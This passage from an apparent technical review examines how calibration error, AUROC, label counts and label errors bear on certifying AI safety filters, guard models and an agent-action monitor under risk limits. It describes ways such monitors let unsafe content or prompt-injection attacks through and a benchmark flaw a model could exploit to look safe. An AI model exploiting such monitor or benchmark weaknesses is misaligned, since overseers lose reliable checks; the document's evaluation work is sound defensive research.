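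These results apply to new cases from the same source as the certification data. They also favour rules that often decline to decide, because Brom and Weigang counted a sample with no certified threshold as having no violation. The number of decisions is therefore as important as the violation rate. With fine-tuned Laya, Learn then Test made about 12% fewer decisions than the point rule, a modest loss for reducing violations from 32.1% to 1.7%. With the weaker released version, it made about two thirds fewer, leaving only 89 decisions per 1,000 items.

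## What a low calibration error says about the cases decided automatically

A low ECE is weak evidence that the cases a system accepts are safe. ECE averages over all cases, including those the system blocks or refers, while selective risk covers only the accepted ones. ECE becomes less informative about the accepted cases as coverage falls.

### From calibration error to selective risk

Suppose a filter allows every prompt with a score S at or below a threshold τ. Let m(S) be the true unsafe share among prompts with that score, so that m(S) − S is the calibration gap. The gap is positive where the scores understate the risk. The unsafe share of the allowed prompts is the average of m(S) over them. Adding and subtracting S gives an identity that Messoudi and Mansar use to explain why naive thresholds fail:

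selective risk = average score of allowed prompts + average gap of allowed prompts

At a threshold of 0.05 in the 1,000-prompt example, the average score of the 600 allowed prompts is (400 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.05) / 600, or 2.3%. Their average gap is (400 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.03) / 600, which is also 2.3%. The sum is the observed 4.7%.

The identity leads to a bound. The average score can't exceed τ. The allowed prompts contribute their coverage times their average absolute gap to ECE, and this contribution can't exceed the whole ECE. Their average gap is therefore at most ECE divided by coverage:

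selective risk ≤ τ + ECE / coverage

In the example, this gives 5% + 0.072 / 0.6 = 17%, which is true but not much use when the actual risk is 4.7%.

The bound loosens quickly as coverage falls. An ECE of 0.02 permits an excess of up to 4 percentage points at 50% coverage and up to 20 points at 10% coverage. For example, a classifier might give 100 of 1,000 prompts a score of 0.01, although 21 of them are unsafe, and be perfectly calibrated on the other 900. Its ECE would be 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, which most people would call excellent. If a filter allowed only those 100 prompts, 21% of the prompts it allowed would be unsafe. The bound guarantees an excess of at most one point at 10% coverage only if the ECE is 0.001 or less.

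The benefit of recalibration also depends on which score levels it corrects. In the running example, the three highest levels account for 0.058 of the 0.072 ECE. Correcting only those levels would cut ECE fivefold, to 0.014, but would not change the probabilities for the 600 prompts that a 5% limit can admit. The 400 prompts scored 0.01 would keep that score, although 3% of them are unsafe. Correcting only the two lowest levels would cut ECE by only a fifth but would fix every probability that matters at this limit.

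A classifier can have an ECE of zero without being useful, as the earlier model with the same confidence on every case showed. For the 1,000 prompts, the equivalent is a constant score of 0.288, which only lets the operator allow all of them or none. Messoudi and Mansar found a less extreme example in practice with Kev, a small open decision model. On a task that filters out irrelevant documents, the released version had an ECE of 0.051 and an AUROC of 0.599. Fine-tuning raised ECE to 0.160 and AUROC to 0.810. At a 15% limit, only the fine-tuned version received a certificate, and it removed half of the irrelevant documents.

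### How bins and small samples distort ECE

A published ECE is an estimate of the true calibration error. It tends to be too low when the bins are wide and too high when the sample is small.

Suppose a researcher sorts the example prompts into two bins, split at a score of 0.5. The scores of the 700 prompts in the lower bin add up to 44 expected unsafe prompts, and 48 are unsafe, so the bin adds only 0.004 to ECE. When the error is computed separately for each score, the same prompts add 0.024. The scores of 0.01 and 0.05 understate the number of unsafe prompts by 14 and the score of 0.30 overstates it by 10, so the errors largely cancel within the bin. Binning lowers ECE from 0.072 to 0.052, and all of the error it hides is among low-scoring prompts, where a safety filter sets its threshold. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, apart from sampling noise, binning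 can lower the calibration error but not raise it.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. With few cases in a bin, the observed frequency differs from the true one by chance, and ECE adds up the absolute differences. As *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) points out, even a perfectly calibrated model therefore gets a positive ECE. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) gives an approximate formula for this noise floor:

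expected ECE ≈ (1/N) × √(2/π) × Σ_b √( n_b × p_b × (1 − p_b) )

Here N is the number of test cases, n_b the number in bin b, and p_b the probability at the bin's centre. If the spread of scores stays the same, the noise floor grows roughly in proportion to √(B/N), where B is the number of bins. In one test with 1,000 cases, going from 5 to 50 bins raised the measured ECE from 0.025 to 0.059 and the noise floor from 0.019 to 0.056, so nearly all of the increase in ECE was noise.

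The floor also differs between models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the bias in a squared version of ECE shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. If two guard models are equally well calibrated, the more accurate one will therefore tend to look better calibrated on a small test set.

These problems affect the low calibration error reported in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a monitor that combines fixed rules with a learned risk score to check an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. Platt scaling, fitted on 60 examples, cut the score's ECE from 0.085 to 0.013. Hossain and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins on 128 test examples, 103 of them unsafe.

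If the scores were spread evenly over the bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.108 on a test of only 128 examples, more than the monitor had before recalibration. If all the scores were in the two end bins, the expected ECE would be about 0.017. The paper's Brier score after Platt scaling, 0.041, gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on the spread. For a calibrated score, it implies that the number of unsafe examples would typically differ from the expected number by about 1.8, which is 0.014 of the 128 examples. The gaps in separate bins can't add up to less than this overall gap, so the expected ECE of a calibrated score would be at least about 0.014.

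The reported ECE of 0.013 is therefore about the lowest that could be expected here, even with perfect calibration. Recalibration probably did help, since the Brier score also fell, from 0.051 to 0.041. But the test is too small to distinguish a remaining error of 0.013 from one of, say, 0.03. Hossain and colleagues warn that some bins hold few examples and treat their calibration plot as only a rough guide, but they rely on ECE, which has the same problem because it uses the same bins.

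Despite the low ECE, the full monitor also allowed unsafe plans. It allowed 30 of the 128 plans, and 6 of those 30 (20%) were unsafe. This share is high partly because four in five test plans were unsafe. The monitor caught 94.2% of unsafe plans at every pair of score thresholds the researchers tried, because the rules determined which plans it caught. Recalibrating the score did not change that rate.

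### Errors that averages hide

When unsafe content is rare, ECE is low almost automatically. In traffic with 1% unsafe prompts, a filter that gives every prompt a score of 0 has an ECE of only 0.01, although it lets everything through.

An average over topics or languages can also hide large errors. Brom and Weigang measured an ECE of 0.045 for the released multilingual version of Laya on Portuguese requests after temperature scaling. The ECE was 0.312 for requests about dates and times, and 0.142 for the median group. They note that small groups inflate these figures, but noise is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

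In the running example, the automatically accepted prompts meet a 5% risk limit on average, but those not in English exceed it. Exact recalibration of the whole set gives an ECE of zero, and the limit on the average admits the 600 lowest-scoring prompts. Of the 300 that are not in English, 24 (8%) are unsafe, although their stated probabilities average only 4.7%. The 300 English prompts have the same stated average, but only 1.3% are unsafe.

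### What the Brier score and log loss add

The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probability is the only way to get the best expected score. Unlike ECE, both also reward a score for separating safe cases from unsafe ones, as the earlier split of the Brier score into two parts showed, and neither needs bins. Here are both for the example prompts:

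| Score | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Most coverage at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.072 | 0.096 | 0.361 | 60% |
| Three highest levels corrected | 0.014 | 0.085 | 0.299 | 60% |
| All levels corrected | 0 | 0.084 | 0.292 | 60% |
| 0.288 for every prompt | 0 | 0.205 | 0.600 | 0% |

The constant score ties for the best ECE but has by far the worst Brier score and log loss. However, these proper scores are also averages over all cases, and in the first three rows they improve substantially while the available coverage stays the same.

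Log loss is especially sensitive to confident mistakes. If a model gives an unsafe prompt a 1% chance of being unsafe, the log loss for that prompt is 4.6. If it gives a one-in-a-million chance, the log loss is 13.8. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on seven datasets. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same average ECE, at 12.7% and 12.6%, but their log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. A small Granite Guardian model had about twice their ECE, at 25.8%, but its log loss was 0.63, well below Llama Guard 4's. Ranking these models by ECE alone would miss Llama Guard 4's very confident errors.

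Lek and colleagues also introduce LLaDA-Guard. Most guard models predict a label from the text, but LLaDA-Guard hides words in the text and compares how well it reconstructs them when told the text is safe and when told it is unsafe. It had the lowest average ECE (8.8%), Brier score (0.085) and log loss (0.33) of the 13. But its ECE ranged from 1.9% on one dataset to 16.0% on another, so the average is a poor guide to its ECE on any particular kind of traffic.

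Confident mistakes are the most dangerous for an automatic filter, so Lek and colleagues also report an overconfident error rate, the share of all test cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard did well on this measure too, while Qwen3Guard, which was the best on average at ranking unsafe content, did considerably worse.

This rate is closer than ECE to what an operator needs, but it isn't selective risk, because it counts wrongful blocks as well as missed unsafe content and divides by all cases, not just the accepted ones. In the running example, the raw scores give 48 overconfident errors in 1,000 prompts: 28 unsafe prompts labelled safe and 20 safe prompts labelled unsafe. The rate also depends on the scale of the scores. A high enough temperature would push every confidence below 90% and reduce the rate to zero, but the filter could still allow the same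 600 prompts, including the same 28 unsafe ones.

### Calibration error and certificates for the same models

The most direct evidence comes from Messoudi and Mansar, who report both ECE and the result of certification with Learn then Test. One of their datasets, ATBench, consists of recorded actions by AI agents, about half of them unsafe. They used 250 cases for certification and 250 for testing. The table shows the results at a 15% limit with δ = 0.10. PCA-Ridge is a simple classifier they trained on another model's text embeddings, and the others are decision models.

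| Model | ECE | AUROC | Certified | Safe cases allowed | Unsafe share of allowed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev, fine-tuned | 0.059 | 0.938 | Yes | 89.3% | 14.6% |
| Jev | 0.076 | 0.768 | No | – | – |
| Span-01 | 0.101 | 0.779 | No | – | – |
| PCA-Ridge | 0.151 | 0.882 | Yes | 67.9% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.230 | 0.842 | Yes | 55.7% | 12.0% |
| Kev, as released | 0.255 | 0.457 | No | – | – |
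| Solar-Decide | 0.274 | 0.688 | No | – | – |

GPT-6-Luna's ECE was three times Jev's, but only GPT-6-Luna received a certificate. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference in ECE, because the 95% intervals do not overlap (0.064 to 0.141 for Jev and 0.181 to 0.285 for GPT-6-Luna). Jev may even be close to perfectly calibrated, since its measured ECE of 0.076 is not far above the noise floor, which is about 0.063 for 250 cases spread evenly over ten bins.

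Jev also had no acceptable threshold that admitted at least 25 certification cases under the empirical rule, which requires only that the observed risk be within the limit, so the strictness of the statistical test was not the only obstacle. When the researchers simply set Jev's threshold to 0.15, it allowed about six of the 250 test cases, and two were unsafe. At such low coverage, the bound of τ plus ECE divided by coverage is above 100%.

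In this table, only the three models with the highest AUROC have certificates. The pattern is similar but less consistent across all 47 model-dataset pairs in the study. At the 15% limit, 17 of the 18 pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.90 received a certificate, compared with 7 of the other 29. Of the 12 pairs with an ECE below 0.10, 9 received one, compared with 15 of the other 35. A low ECE was therefore associated with certification, but a high AUROC was a much better predictor. The cut-offs are arbitrary and the pairs share models and data, so these counts are only descriptive.

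The most extreme case is Qwen3Guard on a dataset of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it. Half of the inputs were attacks, so scoring every input 0 would have given an ECE of 0.50, and Qwen3Guard's ECE was 0.474. With the threshold set to 0.15, nearly half of the inputs it allowed were attacks. But its AUROC was 0.968, and with a much lower threshold chosen by certification, it allowed 93.1% of the safe inputs, and only 13.5% of all the inputs it allowed were attacks.

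### Measuring and fitting calibration on accepted cases

Researchers can answer much of this criticism by computing ECE on the accepted cases alone. For the 600 allowed prompts in the example, this selective calibration error is 14/600, or 0.023. The bound on selective risk then no longer divides by coverage, and errors among blocked prompts can't affect the result.

An engineer can also fit the recalibration map to the range of scores where cases are decided automatically. A single temperature for all cases may fit the middle of the range well and the extremes badly. Brom and Weigang saw signs of this with the English version of Laya when a wrong action cost 100 times as much as a review. Temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.059 to 0.047 but raised the average cost per item from 0.83 to 1.01. The increase comes from a rise in wrong actions from one to five among 1,000 items, so it is suggestive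 at best.

Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, train a selector and a recalibration map together. The selector rejects a chosen share of cases, and the map corrects the confidence of the rest. Because the two are trained together, the selector can reject the cases that a simple map can't fit. They tested this on photographs of cells, where the model has to identify a genetic treatment, and on distorted everyday images. Both test sets differed from the data used for fitting. The selection results in the table are averages over coverage levels from 50% to 100%.

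| Method | ECE, cells | Accuracy, cells | ECE, everyday images | Accuracy, everyday images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, all cases accepted | 0.055 | 27.4% | 0.041 | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling, most confident cases accepted | 0.071 | 35.3% | 0.048 | 55.3% |
| Selector and temperature trained together | 0.039 | 21.8% | 0.026 | 50.0% |

Training the two parts together lowered ECE on both datasets, but on the cell images it made the accepted answers less accurate than the full set of answers. The selector tended to reject confident cases there, which were more often correct. Accepting only the most confident cases gave the highest accuracy on both datasets and the highest ECE of the three methods.

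Zollo and colleagues distinguish selective calibration from selective accuracy. In their example, a model states a confidence of 0.7 for two groups of cases, but it is right 99% of the time in one group and 70% of the time in the other. A selector that rejects the first group and keeps the second improves calibration but raises the error rate among the cases it keeps. This may suit a doctor who will weigh the probability against other evidence, but selective calibration is the wrong objective for a filter that acts on its own.

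Selective calibration therefore fixes the mismatch between the cases ECE averages over and the cases the system decides. It doesn't make the accepted cases safe, because cases with a 20% chance of being unsafe can have a perfectly accurate score of 0.20. It also leaves fewer cases to measure. With the same bins and a similar spread of scores, the noise floor for a fifth of the test set is more than twice as high as for the whole set.

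To apply a risk limit, the operator doesn't need most of this detail. By the identity, selective risk depends only on the average score of the accepted cases, which is known, and their average gap. To estimate that gap, the operator has to count the unsafe cases among the accepted ones and allow for chance, which the certification test already does.

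## Why a strict risk limit can leave no useful coverage

A system may be unable to decide any cases within a strict risk limit for several reasons, each with its own remedy. Unsafe cases may be so common, or look so much like safe ones, that no threshold meets the limit. A threshold that meets the limit may exist, but the operator may have too few labelled cases to certify it. The classifier may also make some errors at its highest confidence, where no threshold can screen them out, and some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

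### The ratio a threshold has to reach

Let π be the share of all cases that are safe. At a given threshold, the system allows a fraction A_safe of the safe cases and a fraction A_unsafe of the unsafe ones. The unsafe share of the allowed cases is within the limit α if

(1 − π) × A_unsafe / [(1 − π) × A_unsafe + π × A_safe] ≤ α

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives what Uddin and colleagues call the feasibility condition:

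A_safe / A_unsafe ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

The left side is how many times likelier the system is to allow a safe case than an unsafe one. Recalibrating with a strictly increasing map doesn't change it, because the thresholds still allow the same cases. The right side depends only on the traffic and the limit. Here are the ratios for the 1,000 example prompts, of which 71.2% are safe:

| Allow scores up to | Safe prompts allowed | Unsafe prompts allowed | Ratio |
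|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.5% | 4.2% | 13.1 |
| 0.05 | 80.3% | 9.7% | 8.3 |
| 0.30 | 91.6% | 16.7% | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 97.2% | 37.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

A 10% limit needs a ratio of 3.6, which the first three thresholds reach. A 5% limit needs 7.7, which only the first two reach. A 1% limit needs 40, but the highest ratio available is 13, at the strictest threshold. The classifier would have to be three times as selective at that threshold to allow anything under a 1% limit.

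The required ratio also depends heavily on how common unsafe prompts are. A 1% limit would need a ratio of 99 if half of the prompts were unsafe, as in many benchmarks, but only 5.2 if 5% were unsafe. At 5%, the example classifier could allow every prompt with a score up to 0.30, or 88% of the traffic, provided it still allowed the same fractions of safe and unsafe prompts.

AUROC is a poor guide to whether a threshold will reach the ratio, because it averages over all thresholds, and only a very high AUROC guarantees that one will. AUROC is the area under the curve of A_safe plotted against A_unsafe. If every threshold falls short of a required ratio C greater than 1, the curve stays below the line of slope C through the origin, so the area can't exceed 1 − 1/(2C). If AUROC is above that value, some threshold must meet the limit. Uddin and colleagues prove this for concave curves, but the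 argument works for any shape.

In the example, this value is 0.988 at a 1% limit and 0.935 at a 5% limit. The actual AUROC of 0.92 is below both values, so it doesn't guarantee any coverage at either limit. Even so, the 5% limit allows 60% coverage, while the 1% limit allows none.

The results of Uddin and colleagues show that the share of safe cases can affect coverage more than the quality of the ranking does. They use a gate to decide when a simple model can replace a slower one, and allowing more added prediction error makes more replacements count as safe. The limit on unsafe replacements was 20% throughout, and the coverage figures are averages over 35 datasets. The required ratios are calculated from the condition above.

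| Share of safe cases | Required ratio | Median AUROC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 26.8 | 0.71 | 0% |
| 0.16 | 21.0 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 0.43 | 5.3 | 0.54 | 0.3% |
| 0.66 | 2.1 | 0.57 | 24.3% |
| 0.74 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 44.6% |
| 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 66.1% |

The gates that ranked inputs best had no coverage, while a gate with an AUROC of 0.59 covered two thirds of the inputs. In the last row, the required ratio is below 1, so replacing the slow model on every input would meet the limit on average, and the gate hardly needed to rank anything. In the second row, the gate had to pick out a group that was 80% safe from inputs that were only 16% safe. This isn't a controlled comparison, because changing the tolerance changes which inputs count as safe, and therefore the gate's task. But the required ratio varies by a factor of 30, far more than the small differences in AUROC could offset.

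### How many labels a certificate needs

A threshold that truly meets the limit can still fail the certification test if it accepts too few labelled cases. Messoudi and Mansar give the minimum number. If a threshold accepts n certification cases and none of them is unsafe, it passes when (1 − α)^n is at most δ, so

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ = 0.05, a 5% limit requires 59 accepted cases without an error, a 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995, which is roughly 3 divided by the limit. With one error, the requirement rises to 93 cases at the 5% limit and 473 at the 1% limit.

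These minimums include only accepted cases, so if a threshold accepts 40% of the traffic, about 750 cases must be labelled to get 299 accepted ones. Testing five thresholds with a union bound raises the minimum at a 1% limit from 299 to 459 accepted cases.

Real classifiers make errors, and the number of labels then depends mostly on how close the true error rate is to the limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate the chance that a threshold gets a certificate, which they call its availability. The calculation has two steps:

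1. Find the largest number of errors with which the threshold would still pass.
2. Compute the probability of that many errors or fewer at the true error rate.

In the running example, the threshold at 0.01 passed a 5% limit with 12 unsafe prompts among 400, the maximum allowed. If the true unsafe share is 3%, another sample of 400 accepted prompts would pass only about 58% of the time, so certification depended a good deal on luck.

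Priye and colleagues calculated how many accepted cases each group needs for an 80% chance of passing a 10% risk limit. The groups, which might be different tools or policy categories, each have their own certificate and split a total δ of 0.05 equally.

| Groups to certify | True error rate | Accepted cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
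| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Going from one group to 500 roughly triples the number of cases required per group and raises the total from 179 to 300,000. Raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% multiplies the number of cases required by 30. This is because the random error in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the margin between the true error rate and the limit from five percentage points to one takes roughly 25 times as many cases.

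The same effect determines which of the example's thresholds an operator can certify at the 5% limit. By a standard approximation, the threshold at 0.01, with a true unsafe share of 3%, needs about 630 accepted prompts for an 80% chance of passing. The threshold at 0.05, with a true unsafe share of 4.7%, needs about 26,000. It also meets the limit and accepts 50% more prompts, but few operators could gather enough accepted prompts to certify it.

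The image-classifier experiment in *ShiftGuard* shows how having too few labels can reduce coverage. It certified thresholds for one classifier, which had an accuracy of 92.9%, using 250, 500 or 1,000 labelled images. The entropy score measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the ten possible labels. The distance score measures how far the classifier's internal representation of an image lies from the average for the predicted label. The table shows test coverage at a 5% risk limit.

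| Score | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Entropy, confidence and distance combined | None | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance | None | None | 62.0% |

The entropy score is the same in all three columns, so its gain of 14 percentage points comes entirely from the additional labels. Even with 1,000 labels, the threshold certified for the 5% limit was stricter than the test images required. A more lenient threshold, certified for a 10% limit, accepted 94.0% of those images with an error rate of 4.45%.

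Part of the shortfall came from a union bound over 315 rules, which covered every score, threshold and sample size in the experiment. With this correction, a threshold must accept at least 171 images to pass a 5% limit, even if none of them is an error. That is more than two thirds of a 250-image labeled sample.

The entropy score could do this because few of its errors were among its most confident answers. When each score accepted its most confident half of the 10,000 test images, 8 answers were wrong with the entropy score and 48 with the distance score. At 70% coverage, the distance score had an error rate of 2.2%, so about four errors would be expected where the test permitted none. A weaker ranking therefore requires more labels, even for a limit it can meet.

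### Confident errors and the risk floor

Tightening a threshold normally lowers the error rate. But if the classifier makes some of its errors with the highest confidence, no threshold can bring the error rate below a certain level. In the running example, this minimum is 3%, because all 400 prompts in the lowest group share one score.

Asking a model to reason before it answers can create this problem. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and ran it with and without written reasoning on nine test sets. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. They then tightened the threshold on each test set until the classifier flagged no more than 1% of the safe texts. Under that limit, it caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

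Their explanation is that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, including the scores of texts the model misclassifies. In one example, a user asked for a short video script about making money with AI tools. The model initially gave this harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe. Its reasoning then turned to scams and vulnerable people, and the probability rose to 99%. Across the test sets, the average unsafe probability of wrongly flagged texts rose steadily as the reasoning continued.

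XSTest and HarmBench are the extreme cases. On XSTest, the reasoning classifier caught 97.4% of the unsafe responses at its ordinary threshold and wrongly flagged 17.9% of the safe ones. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught none, because some safe responses scored at least as high as every unsafe one. It also caught none on HarmBench at that limit. The classifier's 84.8% accuracy on XSTest does not reflect this failure.

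These results concern false alarms, so they apply most directly to a system that blocks high-scoring content automatically and refers the rest. The feasibility condition applies to such a system with safe and unsafe swapped. If half the texts are unsafe, keeping wrongful blocks within 5% of all blocks requires the classifier to block unsafe texts at least 19 times as often as safe ones. Taken at face value, the averages give a ratio of about 40 without reasoning and 14 with it, so at that threshold the classifier would meet the limit without reasoning but fail it with reasoning, even though reasoning makes it more accurate.

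Coarse scores can have a similar effect. Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model, to state its confidence from 0 to 100. With reasoning switched off and false alarms held to 1%, the model caught 10.0% of the unsafe texts using its stated confidence and 30.6% using its token probabilities. On five of the nine test sets, it caught none using its stated confidence. Chegini and colleagues suggest that the threshold can't be finely adjusted when a model uses only a few distinct values.

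Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found the same kind of floor in question answering. To compute semantic entropy, one of the scores they tested, they sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much they varied. This score can flag errors when a model that doesn't know the answer gives a different one each time, but not when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Qwen3-4B had a semantic entropy of zero on many general-knowledge questions, including some it answered correctly and some it got wrong, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. The AUROC was still 0.844 because the score worked well on the remaining questions.

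For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, scores based on entropy could bring the error rate down to 15% only at very low coverage. When Phillips and colleagues set a threshold to meet a strict target, the error rate on test questions was well above that target.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Errors in the labels can produce a floor even for a perfect classifier. Suppose that a fraction η of the labels are wrong, whatever the case or the score. If the true unsafe share of the allowed cases is r, the measured share is

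r × (1 − η) + (1 − r) × η

With r = 0, the measured risk equals η. If 3.3% of labels are wrong, a filter that never allows an unsafe prompt still has a measured risk of 3.3%, so it cannot be certified at 1% however much data is collected. To meet a 5% limit, a filter's true risk would have to be below 1.8%.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. The estimate comes from searching the sets for suspicious labels and having people check them. Most of these sets involve more clear-cut judgments than whether a prompt is harmful, so safety labels are probably wrong more often.

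The available figures for safety data support this, although none measures the error rate directly. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to relabel 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets. The models agreed completely on 20,133, and the other 12,327 (38%) went to human experts. Complete agreement required the same type of harm as well as the same safe/unsafe label, so the share with a disputed safe/unsafe label must be smaller than 38%.

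*CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit in which auditors changed a label only if all three agreed. The rates of changed labels were 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat, two common safety datasets. The audit concentrated on content that the dataset labeled safe but the CourtGuard system flagged, so it gives little evidence about safe content mislabeled as unsafe. The auditors were also judging the system's own reasoning, which may have swayed them.

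Developers who study their own models' mistakes also blame many of them on the labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews the remaining failures of a guard model for prompts and concludes that most of the supposedly harmful prompts the model missed were mislabelled in the benchmarks. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a manual check of another guard model's errors and attributes a "substantial share" to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. Both reports come from people with an interest in blaming the labels, but the examples in *GLiGuard* include prompts about covert poisoning or lethal methods that were labelled safe.

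Correcting the labels would help the running example, but not enough to meet a 1% limit. If half of the 12 unsafe labels in the lowest group were wrong, the group's unsafe share would fall from 3% to 1.5%. Reviewing only those 12 would bias the share downward, because some of the 388 prompts labelled safe may be unsafe. If 1% of them were, the group would have about four more unsafe prompts.

Faults in a benchmark can also make a model look safer than it is. Shen found that in the version of TruthfulQA used for the experiments on small models, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose the first option would have scored 100% and could have been certified at almost any risk limit. After Shen shuffled the options, the same strategy scored 24.8%.

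### Which cause explains which refusal

Shen's results for 22 model-task pairs show the causes in a single experiment. The eleven models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the two tasks were the school science questions from ARC-Challenge and the shuffled TruthfulQA questions. For each task, Shen used 200 questions to fit Platt scaling and certify a threshold at δ = 0.05, with a union bound over the distinct confidence levels. The remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions were used for testing. AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

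| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE after Platt | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE after Platt | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.022 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.091 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.116 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.015 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.059 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.026 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.030 | 0.581 |
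| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.033 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.071 | 0.629 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.070 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 0.503 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.040 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.036 | 0.468 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.027 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.030 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.088 | 0.489 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.6% | 0.031 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.091 | 0.527 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.051 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.085 | 0.640 |

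Platt scaling brought ECE down to about 0.02 in the best cases, but only three pairs received a certificate at a 20% limit:

- Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, with 99.8% coverage and an error rate of 8.1% on the test questions
- Qwen2.5-7B on ARC, with 93.3% coverage and an error rate of 10.8%
- Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, with 43.6% coverage and an error rate of 14.2%

No model-dataset pair received a certificate at a 10% risk limit. Calibration doesn't explain which pairs received one at looser limits. Qwen2.5-3B on ARC had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in the table but got no certificate, while Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA got one with an ECE almost five times as high.

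Of the 19 refusals at 20%, 18 come mainly from low accuracy and weak ranking. These pairs were right at most 75.8% of the time, so they could meet the limit only by withholding wrong answers. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, and many were close to chance. Confident errors are part of the reason, because the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every pair, even where the model was usually wrong. Some of these pairs may have had a small group of answers that met the limit, but 200 questions were too few to certify it.

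The feasibility condition explains why Gemma3-12B failed on TruthfulQA and Qwen2.5-14B did not, even though Gemma had a slightly higher AUROC. Gemma answered 67.1% of the questions correctly, and Qwen answered 78.5% correctly. A 20% risk limit therefore required accepting Gemma's right answers at 1.96 times the rate of its wrong ones, compared with only 1.10 times for Qwen.

The remaining refusal at 20%, Gemma3-12B on ARC, was due to the small certification set, not to ranking. The model was wrong on 10.8% of the test questions, so it could have answered all of them and stayed far below the limit. But after correcting for about 20 confidence levels, the study's average, a threshold that accepts all 200 certification questions passes only with about 24 errors or fewer. At the test error rate, we would expect about 22, so a slightly unlucky sample was enough to make it fail.

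A shortage of labels also explains the most striking refusal at 10%. Qwen2.5-14B had a test error rate of 8.1% on ARC while answering nearly every question, and with almost 1,300 test questions, its true error rate is probably below 10%. But to pass at 10% with the same correction, it could have made only about 8 errors on the 200 certification questions, and about 16 were likely. An 80% chance of passing would have required roughly 3,200 questions, or about 1,450 if Shen had fixed a single threshold in advance. Shen argues that a refusal makes a missing capability visible, but this one mostly reflected the size of the certification set, a limitation Shen also acknowledges.

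Messoudi and Mansar's results allow a similar distinction for safety classifiers and document filters. For each of 47 model-dataset pairs, they recorded whether any threshold kept observed risk within the limit on the certification data, and whether Learn then Test certified a threshold at δ = 0.10.

| Limit | Pairs certified | Observed risk within the limit, but not certified | No threshold within the limit |
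|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 13 | 24 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| 15% | 24 | 8 | 15 |
| 20% | 29 | 5 | 13 |
| 40% | 34 | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 36 | 10 | 1 |

At a 5% limit, 37 of the 47 pairs received no certificate. For 24 of them, the data contained no usable threshold even before any allowance for chance, so collecting more of the same labels would probably not have helped. Between 44% and 67% of the cases in these datasets were unsafe (or relevant, for the document filters), so the required ratio ranged from about 15 to 39, which few of the models reached.

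The other 13 had a threshold that looked acceptable but failed the test. More labels might have let some of them pass, but probably not most, since 19 of the 23 thresholds that the empirical rule chose at 5% exceeded the limit on test data.

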